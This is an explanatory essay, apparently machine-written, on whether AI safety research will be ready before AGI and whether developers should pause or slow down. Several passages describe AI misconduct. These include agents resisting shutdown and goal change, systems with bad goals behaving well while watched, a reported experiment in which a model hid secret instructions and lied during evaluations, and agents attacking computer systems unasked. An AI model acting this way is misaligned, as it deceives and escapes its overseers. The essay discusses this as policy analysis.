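# Will AI safety be ready before artificial general intelligence, and should getting it right come before getting it first?

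## What it would mean for safety to be ready in time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and forecasts of when they will succeed differ by more than a decade. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. AI safety work is the research and engineering meant to stop such systems from causing a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. People disagree about whether researchers will finish that work before the systems exist, and about whether developers should hold the systems back if it is unfinished.

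The core of the work is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the usual reasons why greater intelligence does not bring this about by itself. First, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable system with a foolish goal has no particular reason to drop it. Second, whatever its goal, an agent will usually get further if it stays switched on, stops people from changing that goal and gathers resources. This behavior is harmful if the goal is even somewhat wrong.

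Designing AI is intellectual work, so a sufficiently capable AI could do the research that produces its more capable successors. This is called recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing top experts at nearly everything. How long it would last is an open question. Everitt and colleagues list objections to the idea that it must be explosive. For instance, self-improvement may bring diminishing returns, and faster thinking alone may not be enough, since a dog that thinks faster still cannot beat a decent human at chess. They found these objections far from conclusive. A takeoff of weeks would leave people almost no time to study one generation of systems before the next arrived, while one lasting years would leave much more.

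### What could count as ready

The most demanding standard is a solved theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for something close to it in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and set in a world that has aircraft but no celestial mechanics. One character proposes to aim a spaceplane at the Moon and let the pilot steer. The other, a researcher, replies that nobody can yet plot any path from the Earth to the Moon, and works instead on a toy problem, which is to find the speed and angle at which a cannonball would circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Yudkowsky's point is that people who cannot solve the easy version should not expect the hard version to go well. The researcher accepts that a theorem about a vacuum cannot guarantee a real launch, but thinks it might raise the chance of success from roughly zero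 to something better.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, drew a different lesson from the same rocket. Asked whether the field would solve the alignment problem before time ran out, Shlegeris answered that "solving" might be an unclear way to put the goal. Before the first moon launch, the interesting question was whether that rocket would get there, which has a yes-or-no answer. On this view, a safe outcome does not require a finished theory, since engineers may succeed with partial understanding or luck. Shlegeris was also unsure that the first AGI was the right thing to watch, and suggested looking at how much of what AI systems control ends up serving human purposes.

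That seems right for judging the outcome afterwards. It helps less before a launch, when the people deciding have only an estimate of the risk and must ask whether it is low enough to accept. Engineers in some dangerous industries write the estimate down as a safety case, a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) applies the idea to AI. The arguments it describes can rest on strong control measures, or on evidence that a system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should owe the public a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, certified by a neutral third party.

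Some developers doubt that they will have such an argument in time. A post on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, where Carlsmith works, defends trial and error with about six overlapping safeguards. It concedes that this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. A system built that way might well turn out safe, but whether it would have counted as ready depends on which of these standards one uses.

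### Carlsmith's definition

In the opening essay of a series on the alignment problem, Carlsmith defines success as avoiding a loss of control while still gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence. Loss of control means that AIs seeking power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. This could happen even if many AIs had different aims and kept fighting and trading among themselves, as long as they held all the power between them. Power that people hand over willingly does not count. The benefits are whatever good a well-directed superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases, and "access" means only that some people could obtain them if they chose to.

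Any loss of control is a failure. Carlsmith then distinguishes several ways of not failing:

- People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent AI agents. This is the present situation.
- They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but cannot safely draw on the agents' main useful abilities. They might, say, use them only for mathematics.
- They *solve* it if they build the agents, keep control and can safely draw on those abilities.

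Safety without the benefits is what Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure", and he would take it if necessary.

Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment sets a lower bar than the phrase may suggest. It does not require methods that work for the most powerful AI physically possible, safety that lasts forever, or an AI that fully shares human values. A safe assistant that is only just superintelligent could help people with all of that later. The definition also does not require that a careful developer be able to keep up with a reckless one. This omission matters a lot for timing, because safety can be ready for one developer without being ready for everyone. By this definition, one company can solve alignment while the world still loses control, because a rogue system is already loose or a stronger rival is careless.

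### Which deadline matters

Safety needs to be ready before the first system that can do irreversible harm arrives, whether or not that system is called AGI, which is where people usually set the deadline. Mistakes before then can be expensive and even deadly, but people survive to learn from them.

The two dates may not coincide, partly because AI abilities grow unevenly. Carlsmith expects that even AI short of full superintelligence will be strongly superhuman in some key domains. A system that excelled at breaking into computers but couldn't run a hotel would fail most tests for AGI and could still be very dangerous.

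The deadline also depends on how much power people have already given to AI systems. At one extreme in Carlsmith's account, a system escapes from a secure laboratory where it was only undergoing safety tests. At the other, AIs are already running companies, courts and armies when they start to go rogue, so a far less capable system could do permanent damage. Wide deployment can therefore bring the deadline forward without any advance in AI. For a sufficiently capable system, the deadline falls before release, during the developer's own testing.

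The deadline is awkward for ordinary engineering, which relies on testing a thing under the conditions it will face. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith says the central difficulty is that nobody can directly and safely test beforehand how a system will behave once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Developers have to test a weaker system, or use a less realistic setting, and infer from the results how the dangerous system would behave.

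The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a version of this trap in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he considered learning machines that might one day control the nuclear button. Getting enough experience from real nuclear wars to train them would probably have wiped out humanity, so their makers would have to train them on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine could win on points while the country was destroyed.

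### Three factors

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes what he calls a highly simplified toy model of the race between safety and capability. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety is ready in time if C(t) ≤ S(t) at every time t for every developer whose systems could do irreversible harm, where C(t) is the developer's frontier and S(t) is its safety range (the notation is not Carlsmith's). The condition has to hold for every such developer because one that breaks it is enough to endanger the rest.

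Three factors decide whether the condition holds:

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It raises S. Examples are better control over an AI's motivations, limits on what it is able to do, and stronger defences in the outside world.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves. It estimates where C and S are and where they are heading, through tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts and safety cases.
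- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. It keeps C down. A company's own caution can do this, and so can limits on computing power, agreements between rivals, or law.

Carlsmith compares developing AI to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that shows some of it (risk evaluation), and they can stand still until the way is clear (restraint). Safety progress does little for developers who cannot see the risks, and neither it nor risk evaluation helps much if they cannot pause.

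The model depends on an implicit choice about acceptable risk. Safety is a matter of degree, and Carlsmith notes that one can use the model with any probability of failure. Someone who tolerates a 5% chance of catastrophe will draw the line S much higher than someone who tolerates one in a million. Two people looking at the same system and evidence can therefore disagree about whether safety is ready.

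Carlsmith also separates how hard the problem is, which nature settles, from how well civilisation responds, which is partly up to people. With h standing for a possible level of difficulty, the overall risk is

P(failure) = Σ P(h) × P(failure | h),

summed over all the levels that might turn out to be real. Some disagreements concern P(h), for example whether ordinary training tends to produce AIs that secretly work against their makers. Others concern P(failure | h), that is, how competently companies and governments would behave given a problem of that difficulty. Carlsmith's advice is to put effort where it lowers the total most. He warns against insisting on provable safety in the worst imaginable case, which could starve humbler methods that work. He is just as critical of strategies that amount to dying if the problem proves hard.

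### Where the worry comes from

The fear that machines might take over is much older than the field. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for every machine to be destroyed, and cites Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Wiener wrote that to ward off disaster, human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Machines also worked faster than people, so their makers might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished, too late for criticism to be of any use. Wiener therefore argued that someone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really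 desire". For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's article closes by rejecting the assumption that it is always better to rush ahead with new powers.

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued for haste in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), but he attached a condition. In a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints, he reasoned that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Readers quote that proviso more often than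 the opening of the abstract, which says that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

Good did think safeguards needed work. Muehlhauser records that in 1970 Good hoped people would have discussed them thoroughly by 1980. By 1982 he was suggesting that people might have to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems involved in making it ethical.

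In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He argued that a ban on a profitable technology will probably be broken, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, the principle means developing vaccines and sensors before weapons.

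Within AI, the principle favours alignment research over raw capability. Whether AI as a whole should come sooner or later is less clear, because the answer depends on whether one counts superintelligence mainly as a hazard or mainly as a defence. Bostrom later warned about superintelligence, but at the time he listed it among the technologies worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

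### A forecast and a choice

Whether safety will be ready in time is a factual question, separate from whether developers should wait for it, which is a question of priorities. Someone who expects safety to be late may still favour speed because they fear a rival or some other disaster. Someone else may think safety will probably be ready but still want to wait for more certainty, because everyone's life is at stake. The two questions do affect each other, since forecasting readiness requires an assumption about how fast developers will go, which is what people dispute when they argue over priorities.

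The downside of waiting also depends on who waits. If all developers slow down together, AGI comes later but none of them loses its place. A developer that slows down alone may reach AGI second, after a rival that may be less careful.

People hold roughly five views on whether safety should come first. Some say that getting AI right must come before getting it first, because the world can recover from a late arrival but not from a catastrophe. Some would stop development until safety is ready, or slow it so that safety can keep up, a course that the heads of several leading AI companies backed in September 2026. Others think the safest plan is for a careful developer to get there first. Others would accept some risk to avoid a delay, because people will die during it of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. And some expect to work out safety one generation of systems at a time,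 with AI doing more and more of the research.

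## The argument for getting it right before getting it first

People who put safety first usually argue that developers should be willing to finish later, or after a competitor, if that makes a catastrophe less likely, because a catastrophe would be permanent and a delay would not. They also argue that being first with an unsafe system wins nothing, since the winner loses control of it along with everyone else. In their view, the harm would extend beyond everyone alive now to all the people who could have lived later.

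### A delay can be undone

Uncertainty about the danger is a reason to wait, because waiting leaves the decision open. If developers wait two years and then find that the danger was small, they have lost two years but can still go ahead. They can't go back and wait if they have already gone ahead and the danger turns out to be large.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. A one-in-a-trillion chance wouldn't justify delaying a valuable technology, but expert estimates are far higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022. She reported in TIME the next year that nearly half of them saw at least a 10% chance that the effects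 of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. These are opinions, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events. But even if Irving's estimate is fifty times too high, the chance of everyone dying is still 1%, a risk no passenger would accept on a flight.

Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time, and that if developers at some stage don't have enough time to make their next systems safe, humanity dies. In his view, people who accept that this could realistically happen but still oppose restraint are saying about those cases that "our plan is to die". He concludes that people should at least develop the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger turns up. This is easier to defend than slowing down today. He also thinks that restraint could backfire, for example by concentrating power in a few hands or giving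 up ground to authoritarian governments.

Waiting also has to achieve something, or the same danger arrives later. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that one extra year gives the world about eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that time has to be spent usefully. Safety researchers keep working through the year. Governments that could not cooperate before may become able to do so, and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020. People might then agree to wait several more years.

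### Who wins an AI race

The usual objection to waiting is that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. Grace argues in TIME that this reasoning mistakes AI for an ordinary arms race. In an arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither gets ahead, but one of them could still win. In a race to build AI, the AI itself may win instead. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that, although a sprint might break the ice, he can probably sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might sprint.

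Grace had worked out the idea the year before in three small games. Two players each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to build, which costs one unit.

- In the *arms race*, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has.
- In the *suicide race*, everyone loses everything if anyone builds.
- In the *safety-or-suicide race*, any building brings a 50% chance of ruin for all, and if the world survives, the arms race rules apply.

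One player's expected gains and losses are then:

| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

The best choice depends on the chance of ruin. Below 45%, the players are in an arms race, and each should build regardless of what the other does. Above 90%, they are in a suicide race, and neither should build, even if the other does. In between, they are in the mixed game, where each should copy the other. They can both hold off if they trust each other, but otherwise both will build.

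Grace acknowledges inventing the payoffs. They also make losing to a rival exactly as bad as extinction, at ten units each, which tilts the game toward racing. The percentages therefore mean little in themselves, but the games do show that the existence of a rival is not enough reason to hurry. Whether hurrying makes sense depends on how dangerous the technology is and what the rival will do.

The value of finishing first also depends on whether the front-runner knows how to make the system safe. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the writer Scott Alexander accepts that companies that care about alignment might want to get to dangerous AI before companies that don't, but he calls this academic as long as nobody knows how to align such a system. If somebody worked it out, he would want them to win. Until then, a well-meaning team that finished first would make the same mistake its rivals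 would have made.

### The size of the future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much is at stake. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might draw enough computing power from each star for 10⁴² operations a second, while simulating a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷. On these figures, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives every century, so about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for each second that people delay settling it. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he also estimated the loss for biological humans, which comes to more than ten trillion lives a second if each star supports ten billion people.

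This looks like an overwhelming case for speed, and Bostrom says as much before turning it around. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays people can bring about last for years or decades. A delay costs a thin slice of the future, while extinction costs the whole of it. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (An existential risk is one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit what it could become.)

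If the future lasts T years and is about equally good throughout, a delay of D years loses D/T of it. If T is one billion years, 1% of the future is 10 million years. A ten-year delay then makes up for the loss if it raises the chance of survival by one in a hundred million. Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

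He acknowledged that this argument assumes one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy too, and that a life in the distant future counts about as much as one today. He thought the argument would survive some discounting of the future, but that is true only if the discount rate is tiny or falls over time. At a steady 1% a year, the whole future counts for only as much as a hundred years at today's value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million. A one-year delay that cut the risk by several points would still be worthwhile.

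The figures matter much less to people who hold a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist now but not of those who might exist later. On that view, Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person on average, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. The exception is if people alive today might live long enough to share in that vast future. Speed would then matter to them too. His 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers the interests of existing people and leaves the impersonal argument for future work, so he has not withdrawn that argument.

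In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that Bostrom's rule wrongly treats almost every possible future as either nearly worthless or nearly as good as it could be. If many futures fall in between, survival isn't the only thing worth securing, because values, institutions and the distribution of power could also become locked in for the very long term. This needn't favour haste. In a short note for AI Impacts, Grace argues that care would be worth a lot even if AI carried no risk of extinction, since the first systems shape the ones that follow and different starting points may lead to very different outcomes. Hurrying means accepting whichever future can be reached first. But if power can be locked in, it also matters more who builds AGI first, which helps the case for racing.

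Bostrom's argument shows that lost time matters little, but his enormous numbers make it easy to overlook that other things could destroy civilisation during a delay. In 2002 Bostrom had favoured getting superintelligence early partly as a defence against such risks. Suppose those other risks came to 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end them. A ten-year delay would then lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point, so it would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to be worthwhile. That is a far higher bar than one in a hundred million, though a delay that brought real safety progress could still clear it.

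### Whether a stop would ever end

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) makes the same argument about lopsided stakes for policy. She says many well-informed people worry about over-regulating AI or getting the rules slightly wrong. She thinks the stakes of too much regulation are "minuscule" compared with those of too little. Badly designed rules don't trouble her much either, because they mostly slow things down by accident.

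The second claim is weaker than the first. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues against it with an invented scene in an AI company. Alice has spent two months looking into a possible danger and has found nothing yet. Her manager orders her to drop it and work only on what a new safety law requires, or be fired. Such a rule takes time from people who might have found the real problem, so it can make a company both slower and less safe. Grace is probably right that most bad rules just cause delay. Whether the delay helps depends on what safety researchers can do in that time.

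Her larger claim, that too much restraint does little harm, depends on the restraint ending someday. By Bostrom's definition, a world that never developed superintelligence might count as an existential failure, since it would have given up most of its potential for good. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks a pause would lead to such a world. In wolajacy's account, AI is driven by steadily improving computer chips and a huge rise in investment. Investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding that would be hard to reverse. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Bostrom seems to take the possibility of never building it seriously too. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a summary of his 2026 paper,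 includes among the dangers of a pause that it could become permanent.

Grace finds it hard to believe that delaying AGI would mean never getting it, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable forever. She compares the worry to a person on fire asking her not to put out the flames in case they could never get warm again. She also finds it odd to take an enormous risk today to stop later generations from making the choice for themselves. She says she may be missing something, as she also said of this worry in 2022.

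The historical record of pauses in technology is mixed. Biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them under new guidelines, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became a complete phase-out. Grace's 2022 list of technologies that people have held back includes vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace used the list to show that restraint is ordinary, but the strep A case also shows that it can outlast its usefulness by decades.

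Still, a delay of decades isn't permanent, and the investment argument doesn't show that a stop would be permanent either. If chips keep improving, the same training run gets cheaper each year, whatever investors think. A permanent stop would probably need laws or a taboo that lasted in every country able to break them.

A rough calculation shows how likely a permanent stop would have to be to outweigh the safety gained. Suppose a stop would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and count a world without superintelligence as worth nothing, although this undervalues a world full of living people. If q is the chance that the stop never ends, stopping is better when (1 − q) × 0.9 > 0.8, or when q is below about 11%. Someone who puts that chance at one in fifty can therefore set the objection aside, but at one in four it holds unless the stop reduces the risk by much more than 10 percentage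 points.

### Care against haste

The argument so far compares reaching AGI early with reaching it late. A developer with a rival has a different worry, that the rival will reach it first. If the future holds 10³⁸ lives instead of 10¹⁰, a safe win is worth more whichever of them achieves it, so Bostrom's numbers don't change the choice between a safe win by the developer and one by the rival.

A small model makes the trade-off visible. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer gets there first with probability p, and its system is safe with probability s. A safe system of its own is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the rival gets there first, the outcome is worth k on average. The expected value is then

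p × s + (1 − p) × k = k + p(s − k).

The last term is what the developer adds by competing instead of leaving the field to its rival. Care therefore beats haste if

p_care(s_care − k) > p_haste(s_haste − k).

Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of beating its rival if it hurries and a 50% chance if it is careful, and a hurried system has a 60% chance of being safe. Whether being careful is the better choice then depends on how safe the careful system would be and how good the rival's success would be.

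| Assumption | k | s_care | Care | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care buys a lot of safety | 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.30** | 0.24 |
| Care buys only a little | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.20 | **0.24** |
| The rival's success is worthless | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | **0.48** |

The argument for care holds only if care makes the system meaningfully safer and a rival's success is not close to worthless. With k, the value of a rival's success, at 0.3, the careful developer's system has to be at least 78% likely to be safe to make up for the lost chance of being first. If care raises that likelihood, s_care, to 0.9, care is the better choice as long as k is above 0.1. If care raises it only to 0.7, k has to be above 0.43, so people who doubt that extra time helps have a stronger reason to race.

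When k is higher than s_haste, haste is worse than not competing, because the developer would be displacing a rival who would probably do better. This is another form of Alexander's point that there isn't much reason to want a developer in the lead if it doesn't know how to make its system safe.

The model assumes that taking care greatly reduces a developer's chance of being first, which may be unfair. In *Want to win the AGI race*, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that a company's ability to align AGI could well be what limits its deployment. If so, safety work also helps a company win the race. Even with k at 0, care is the better choice once the careful developer's chance of being first rises from 50% to 54%. If both developers slow down together, the two values of p are equal, and care is the better choice whenever it makes the system any safer.

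The model also treats k as fixed, although safety research can spread. If a careful developer publishes what it learns, its rival's system may become safer too. If this raises k from 0 to 0.1 in the last row of the table, care is worth 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 in total, against 0.48 for haste. In Grace's larger spreadsheet model, the effect is strong enough to determine the best strategy. She describes a case that seems to call for racing, in which unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed. Putting everything into safety cuts the developer's chance of being first from 50% to zero. It is still the best choice, because half of the safety work carries over to the rival, and losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning with an unsafe system.

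People disagree about k for two reasons, because it is the chance that the rival's system is safe multiplied by how good the future would be if the rival then ran it. A value of 0.3 could describe a careless rival with decent aims, or a careful one whose rule would be much worse. On how good that future would be, Grace suspects that any humans with a vast intelligence to help them would have a similar shot at a good world. The friends she argues with answer that a foolish winner might lock in whatever values it held at the time. A k of zero is hard to believe, though, since it would make life under the rival no better than extinction. If the rival's system had only a 30% chance of being safe, and its future were a third as good, k would still be 0.1, which is about the break-even point between care and haste when care adds a lot of safety.

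Even those who most want to stop take k into account. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the group would have American developers start again "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

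## Stopping until safety is ready, or slowing so that it can keep up

People who put safety first disagree about how much time it needs. Researchers at MIRI, which published Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue, think it could take generations, and MIRI's *The Problem* calls for a worldwide halt until safety is ready. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and wants companies to slow down without stopping. Much of the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn about a superintelligence by studying current AI.

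### Why MIRI wants to stop

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. But they have to find those ideas themselves, and he doesn't expect them to succeed by trial and error.

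*The Problem*, from early 2025, explains why. Engineers design the process by which a modern AI system learns, rather than designing the system part by part as they would a bridge. This process adjusts an enormous network of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Engineers can measure the outputs, but they have no reliable way to put a particular goal into the network or to check which goal has ended up there. MIRI considers this a more basic problem than choosing the right goal.

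MIRI's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet people ended up wanting things that used to help with that, such as sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects AI training to go wrong in the same way. An AI would pick up goals that match its developers' wishes during training but stop matching them once the AI is capable enough to have new options.

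MIRI thinks more training of the usual kind wouldn't help. The most important method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns what gets it whipped, but doesn't come to care whether the keeper lives. The method also fails when the AI's work is too hard for the raters to judge.

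Developers usually deal with such faults by watching a system fail and correcting it. MIRI thinks this stops working for a superintelligence, because the only way to see how it behaves when it really could take over is to give it the chance. Until then, a system with bad goals would do best to behave well, so good behaviour in a laboratory would be weak evidence that it was safe. Researchers may have a theory about how behaviour in training carries over to behaviour with real power, but they could test it only once, and if it were wrong, nobody would be left to fix it. MIRI calls this having to succeed on the "first critical try". Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't step in soon.

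It is hard to dispute that nobody can safely run the final test. Carlsmith, who is much less pessimistic, also treats this as the central difficulty. But a figure above 90% also requires that most of what researchers learn from weaker systems will be useless later, and MIRI's evidence on this point can support either view. MIRI cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluations and reasoned, rather badly, about when to lie. MIRI worries that people will dismiss such behaviour because the model was bad at it. But a model that deceives badly also gives researchers a chance to study deception while it is harmless. Nobody knows whether a remedy found this way would still work on a model that deceives well.

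MIRI doesn't think a well-funded crash programme would solve the problem either. Its leaders would have to recognise which proposals would get everyone killed, and be willing to reject all of them if necessary, while people around them had strong incentives to oversell their ideas. MIRI thinks too few people could do this. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares suggest using a halt to make humans intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any biological version of this to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the technique, create the people and wait for them to do the research.

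### An off switch and a treaty

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, lasting at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do it without destroying themselves. A ban in the United States and a few allied countries wouldn't be enough, because MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill everyone regardless of who builds it.

Governments could start with what MIRI calls an "off switch", the means to shut down advanced AI projects if they decided to. They would identify who is doing the work, track the chips, and allow advanced development only at a limited number of secure, monitored sites. They would also settle in advance who can order a shutdown and how to carry it out. MIRI hopes that even governments that reject a ban will want an off switch, since it would help in smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading false information during an epidemic.

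Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025, and the AI Futures Project calls it Plan S. Carlsmith describes it as aimed purely at halting further progress, with the United States and China both pushing other countries to join. He calls this approach "red-lighting". It is simpler than an agreement that also has to decide which new systems are safe enough to build, and he accepts that it might be worth having for that reason. But he thinks people should plan what research would continue during a halt and how the halt would end, because a halt that doesn't stop all progress may not last long enough to work those things out later.

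The obvious objection to stopping is that governments will never agree to it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. This shows that countries can make an effort on the necessary scale. But the Allies could see the danger, while many governments today don't believe that AI threatens human survival.

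### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and the world builds superintelligence eleven years later. The authors recommend this course but don't expect it to happen. They wrote it as a story because, in their experience, most AI policies look less workable once somebody tries to describe in detail how those policies would succeed. They included dates to make the story concrete, and they would like something similar to start soon.

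Under the deal, companies publish all their AI research, so each government can see what is happening in the other country and enforce common limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all move forward slowly together. The scenario also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence for computing hardware in which a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose its data centres. Carlsmith says one way to arrange this is to build the approved data centres where the other side could attack them. A different proposal, in which countries restrain each other mainly by threatening sabotage, seems dangerously unstable to him, partly because a country might develop effective defences. Plan A would be exposed to the same problem, though it wouldn't depend on threats alone.

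The publishing and catching up are also meant to prevent a concentration of power, a problem largely separate from alignment. If one company aligned a superintelligence well ahead of everyone else, a tiny group of people, or even one person, would control the world's only aligned superintelligences for some months. The authors think some of that group's options would amount to taking over the world. A delay alone wouldn't prevent this if one company were still far ahead when it ended.

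Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains why the group thinks one or two years would be too few. He doesn't believe researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He writes that getting the risk very low would take many years, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the two countries would have to slow down together. A shorter delay could be enough for someone who would accept a moderate reduction in risk.

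Plan A puts the international deal before any serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the reverse order might be better. They think the American government could already make its companies slow down, with almost no preparation, and then try to extend the arrangement to other countries. Chinese companies would slow down somewhat too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

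### Amodei's case for pacing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, but the leading companies did not pause.

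Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers even one or two more years to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

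That is fair for alignment experiments, but the 2023 letter also asked for shared rules and outside checks, which didn't require better models to study. Three years later, Amodei's own plan starts with outside checks.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Lifland and colleagues report that the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say when those tools should be used. Amodei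 published his essay on a Saturday in September, and by the Monday Gibson (2026) had reported, in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined his call.

The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
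2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
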